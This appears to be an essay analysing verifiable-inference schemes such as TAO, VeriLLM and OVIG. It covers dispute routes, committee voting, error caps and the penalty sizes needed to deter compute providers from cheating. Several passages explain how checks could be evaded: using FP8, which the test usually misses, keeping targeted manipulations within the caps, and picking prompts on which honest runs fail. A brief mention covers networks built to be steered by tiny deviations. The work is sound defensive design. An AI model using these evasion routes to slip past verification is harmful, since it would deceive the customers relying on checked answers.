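Suppose a provider used 4-bit weights and got some elements wrong by 2. The challenger sees that this exceeds 0.06 and demands a proof. The provider must prove to the coordinator what a reference run in FP32 gives, how large the bound is, and that every element lies within it. It can't, so it forfeits the penalty from its deposit. Nobody votes, and the coordinator doesn't need a GPU.

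A provider that used the right weights but added 0.01 to every element could prove that its output lies within the bound, so a challenger that demanded a proof would lose. If the challenger called the committee instead, each member would re-run the multiplication, find a median error about 33 times the cap, and vote to reject.

The committee would also reject an honest output that exceeded a cap, even if the output lay well inside the bound. The bound does not protect an honest provider in TAO because the challenger chooses the route. It serves only to settle flagrant cases with little work.

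### What each route asks the parties to trust

The proof route relies on the proof system, TAO's error formulas and the provider's hardware following IEEE 754. With probabilistic bounds, it also relies on rounding errors behaving like noise. The committee route relies on most sampled members being honest and the caps being right.

Voting deals well with faulty members. If each of five members independently has a 10% chance of voting wrongly, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues apply this principle in VeriLLM by sending a disputed first verdict to a second, larger committee. According to their formula, 24 members are enough for a correct verdict with 99.9% probability if 90% of members are honest and an honest run falls outside the tolerance 1.9% of the time.

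These calculations assume that members make mistakes independently. But if a cap is too low for the provider's new GPU, every honest member will compare the output with the same cap and probably reach the same wrong verdict, so adding members makes that verdict more likely.

*OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme for checking training, shows how a cap can be wrong for everyone. A committee replays parts of a training run and compares gradients using percentile caps with a safety factor of three, as in TAO. Caps learned from a set of mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest intervals when the model trained on general instructions instead, while caps learned from the general instructions rejected none of the mathematics intervals.

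### What a dispute costs

Across the four models that Yao and colleagues tested, the challenger used between 0.39 and 1.24 times the arithmetic of one forward pass to narrow a dispute to one operator and check it. Both extremes came from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The amount varies because some operators need far more arithmetic than others, and not every dispute passes through those operators.

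These figures cover only the challenger's work during the dispute. They must exclude the full run that revealed the discrepancy, since that run alone takes one forward pass. The challenger therefore computes roughly 1.4 to 2.2 forward passes in total. The provider also has work to do, but a committee member re-runs only one of the model's 1,000 to 5,000 operators.

Recording the dispute on the Ethereum test network used about 2 million gas (the network's unit of computing work), roughly nine times as much as posting an undisputed claim. Cutting the graph into more slices reduces the number of messages. On BERT-large, the average number of rounds fell from about 11 with two slices to about 3 with 12 or more.

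### How large the penalty must be

Resolving a dispute takes little work compared with checking every claim, but most cheating will never be disputed. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to make up for the cheating that goes unpunished.

TAO has two ways of catching a cheat. Volunteers can challenge any claim, and the coordinator sends a random sample of claims to a committee at the users' expense. Let $c$ be the total share of claims that receive either kind of check, $e_1$ the false-acceptance rate and $e_2$ the false-rejection rate. The chance of catching a cheat is then

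$$d = c(1-e_1).$$

Suppose a claim earns a reward $R$ and costs $C$ to compute honestly or $C'$ with a cheaper model, and the penalty is $S$. Yao and colleagues give the honest provider an expected profit of $R - C - e_2S$ and the cheat $R - C' - dS$. Honesty pays better if

$$S > \frac{C-C'}{d-e_2}.$$

The numerator is the saving from cheating. If checks cover 5% of claims and miss 0.1% of the cheats among them, $d$ is 4.995%, so with no false rejections the penalty must exceed about 20 times the saving. It must exceed 21 times the saving at a false-rejection rate of 0.3%, the highest rate consistent with TAO's honest runs, and 32 times at VeriLLM's measured rate of 1.9%. As $e_2$ approaches 5%, the required penalty grows without limit, because in the formula honest providers are then fined almost as often as cheats.

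*ReplayAudit* (2026), which audits fine-tuning, gives a similar multiple of 19 at a detection rate of 5%. The multiple is lower because, in its model, a cheater who is caught also loses the gain.

A check on a claim may not cover the part that is wrong. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a cryptographic audit of a 70-billion-parameter model with only a 3-in-161 chance of covering one particular bad section. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 54 times the gain if every job were audited this way, and 537 times if one job in ten were. TAO avoids this problem because its search can follow a discrepancy to any operator.

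Providers don't necessarily need much capital to cover the penalty. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes paying each provider a week late and withholding all unpaid earnings if an audit catches it cheating. A provider that does 2,000 jobs a day would have 14,000 payments at stake. Auditing about 0.008% of its jobs would be enough to make cheating unprofitable, assuming that an audit detects 90% of cheats and that cheating gains no more than the price of the job.

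### Only a checked claim can fail

TAO's formula makes an honest provider pay $e_2S$ on average for every claim, but a provider can lose its deposit only if somebody checks the claim. Yao and colleagues also measured false rejections by running the whole check on every honest input, which gives a rate per check. If $e_2$ is a rate per check, the expected fine is $ce_2S$, and the condition becomes

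$$S > \frac{C-C'}{c(1-e_1-e_2)}.$$

The TAO paper does not contain this derivation. The table compares the two formulas for $c = 5\%$ and $e_1 = 0.1\%$, with all amounts as multiples of the saving from cheating. Expected fines are averages per honest claim at the minimum penalty.

| False-rejection rate | Penalty, TAO's formula | Expected fines, TAO's formula | Penalty, rate per check | Expected fines, rate per check |
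|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 | 0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 0.3% | 21.3 | 0.06 | 20.1 | 0.003 |
| 1.9% | 32.3 | 0.61 | 20.4 | 0.019 |
| 5% | None works | – | 21.1 | 0.053 |

When the false-rejection rate applies to each check, a low rate hardly changes the penalty needed to deter cheating. The larger problem is that honest providers have to pay fines when their work is wrongly rejected. Checking fewer claims doesn't reduce this burden, because each fine then has to be larger.

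Lin and Zhang count losses from false rejections only on audited jobs and reach the same conclusion. If honest providers will accept losing up to 1% of their income to mistaken penalties, and a provider can gain a job's full price by cheating, their system works only if the false-rejection rate is at most 1% of the detection rate. With 90% detection, the limit is 0.9%. At VeriLLM's false-rejection rate of 1.9%, honest providers would lose at least 2.1% of their income, however rare the audits were.

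TAO's formula would be more accurate if challengers could pick out the honest claims that fail. An attacker could do this by searching for prompts on which honest computation exceeds the caps. The provider would then be fined for nearly all of its honest failures, while most cheats on other users' requests would still go unpunished.

Honest jobs are more likely to be rejected when each goes through many checks. In one setting, *OVIG* replays 100 of the 2,000 intervals in a training run and rejects the whole job if any fails. A provider that alters one interval has a 5% chance of having that interval checked. If honest intervals failed independently 0.1% of the time, the audit would reject 9.5% of honest jobs, and no deposit would deter this kind of cheating. The observed failure rate for honest intervals was zero in some tests and up to 0.1% in others.

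*OVIG* assumes that 0.5% of honest jobs fail and includes this rate in its penalty formula, but its published deposits fit a simpler formula that omits it. When the audit replays 1% of intervals, the published deposit is about $2,436. Including the 0.5% failure rate would roughly double it.

### Prizes larger than the fee

Yao and colleagues treat targeted cheating differently in TAO's incentive model. Its profit is $R - C''$, where $C''$ is the cost of computing the manipulated answer. They assume that $C''$ is far larger than the reward $R$, so the attack always loses money.

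The formula leaves out what a changed answer is worth to the provider or to someone paying the provider to change it. A provider might earn a fraction of a cent for running a model that screens loan applications, while one changed decision is worth thousands of dollars to the applicant. The simulated attacks on the learned caps failed, but that doesn't show that an attack always costs more than it earns, especially when the model's top two answers have similar scores.

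*OVIG* does include a private gain, $V$, which the provider keeps only if nobody catches it. Adding this gain to TAO's model and ignoring false rejections and the cost of the attack gives

$$S > \frac{(1-d)V}{d}.$$

At a detection rate of 5%, the penalty must exceed 19 times the prize. If the prize were worth 1,000 times the fee, the provider would have to deposit 19,000 times the fee. A deposit of about 20 times the fee would be enough to deter a provider that only wants to save on computing.

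Those 19,000 fees would still not deter an attack that stayed within the caps, because the test would never detect it ($e_1$ would be 100% and $d$ would be zero).

This is also why one average $e_1$ can mislead. Guo and colleagues' test detected a substituted model much more often than it detected FP8, which it missed about 90% of the time or more. An average over both would look acceptable, but a provider can choose FP8. At a 5% checking rate, a cheat that passes 90% of checks needs a penalty of 200 times the saving, compared with 20 times for a cheat that every check catches.

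A provider that wants to save money can't easily test each answer before submitting it, because the honest run needed for comparison would use up the saving. But it can learn in advance which kinds of request tend to pass. A targeted attacker has probably done the honest run anyway and can submit only the manipulations that pass.

The false-acceptance rate also depends on the model. *Seal, Then Sample* cites a 2026 result by Or Zamir, who constructed networks that behave like ordinary ones but let small deviations in each layer steer the final answer. A rate measured on three ordinary models is weak evidence of the rate for a model built this way. A safer calculation would use the highest false-acceptance rate among the cheats worth attempting, but nobody can measure that rate for attacks they haven't thought of.

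### What the checkers earn

The payments to challengers and committee members also affect how often a test errs. A volunteer in TAO receives a share of the penalty after catching a cheat. Yao and colleagues require this reward to cover the cost of checking a dishonest claim, but a volunteer has to check many honest claims to find a dishonest one. If one claim in 1,000 is dishonest, the reward must pay for about 1,000 re-runs. Volunteers earn less as the system deters more cheating, so the random audits that users pay for should be frequent enough to deter cheating without volunteers.

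The formula for the payoff from challenging an honest claim subtracts the challenger's costs and expected loss of deposit, but omits the reward the challenger would collect if the committee wrongly found the provider guilty. This is harmless for randomly chosen claims when false rejections are rare. But a challenger that knows an honest run will fail could collect the reward almost every time, and requiring a larger deposit from challengers wouldn't deter it.

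Committee pay can also give members an incentive to convict. The paper describes this pay as fixed whatever the outcome, but under its formulas, members receive a fee for clearing a provider and a share of the penalty for finding it guilty. If five members split a quarter of a penalty worth 20 times the saving, each would receive as much as the whole saving, while the fee for clearing a provider only has to cover a member's costs. VeriLLM's example rules remove this incentive by giving members who vote with the majority the same reward for either verdict.

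### A second look before a fine

The right threshold depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose a share $\pi$ of checked claims is dishonest, each missed cheat does harm $H$, and each false rejection costs $K$. A tighter threshold that lowers the false-acceptance rate by $\Delta e_1$ and raises the false-rejection rate by $\Delta e_2$ is worthwhile if

$$\pi\,\Delta e_1\,H > (1-\pi)\,\Delta e_2\,K.$$

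On VeriLLM's figures, tightening the exponent cap from 5% to 3% prevents 0.07% of cheats from passing but rejects another 0.4% of honest work. If 1% of checked claims are dishonest, this is worthwhile only when a missed cheat does at least 566 times as much harm as a false rejection. With a fine equal to the cost of 20 forward passes, the harm must exceed about 11,300 passes. If a rejection only triggers a second look costing two passes, the figure falls to about 1,130. (These are illustrative calculations, not results from the VeriLLM paper.)

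A system that rechecks rejected work before imposing a penalty can therefore set its first threshold much closer to the error expected from honest work. Even if the first test checked 5% of claims and rejected 5% of the honest ones it checked, only one honest claim in 400 would need a second check. If each second check took two passes, these checks would add about 0.5% to total computation.

Other systems already separate the two stages in some form. In *EigenAI*'s light audits, a few randomly chosen nodes re-run a result but cannot impose a fine. A fine requires a full challenge and agreement from at least two thirds of a committee. Lin and Zhang let the judge abstain when it can't explain a difference, and allow appeals and human review.

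The second check has to use a different test, because repeating the comparison with the same caps would usually repeat the mistake. TAO's committee works from agreed inputs but applies the same kind of learned caps that started the dispute. It would be better to re-run the disputed operator on the provider's declared type of GPU, with the same software and batch size. Cankaya's experiments suggest that an honest output would then usually match the re-run bit for bit, and a match would clear the provider even if the output had failed a cap.

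Reducing mistaken fines would also make larger fines acceptable. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) write in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that existing systems take only part of a provider's deposit after a failed check, partly because rounding differences can make honest work fail. Each partial fine shrinks the deposit, so the next fine is smaller, but the saving from cheating stays the same. Using published settings for three systems, they calculate that constant cheating could raise a provider's profit by 1.5% to 8%, even though a single act of cheating would be unprofitable. Taking the whole deposit removes this advantage, and requiring the provider to restore its deposit after every fine would, in principle, also remove it.

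Some claims would still fail a cap, lie inside the derived bound and have no exact match, perhaps because the provider's records were incomplete. For these, the coordinator could withhold payment and give the customer the committee's result, but leave the deposit alone. An honest provider would lose one fee, and a targeted attacker would lose what it stood to gain from that claim. This would not deter an attacker if nobody checked its other manipulated answers, so customers would need to have every high-stakes answer checked before acting on it.
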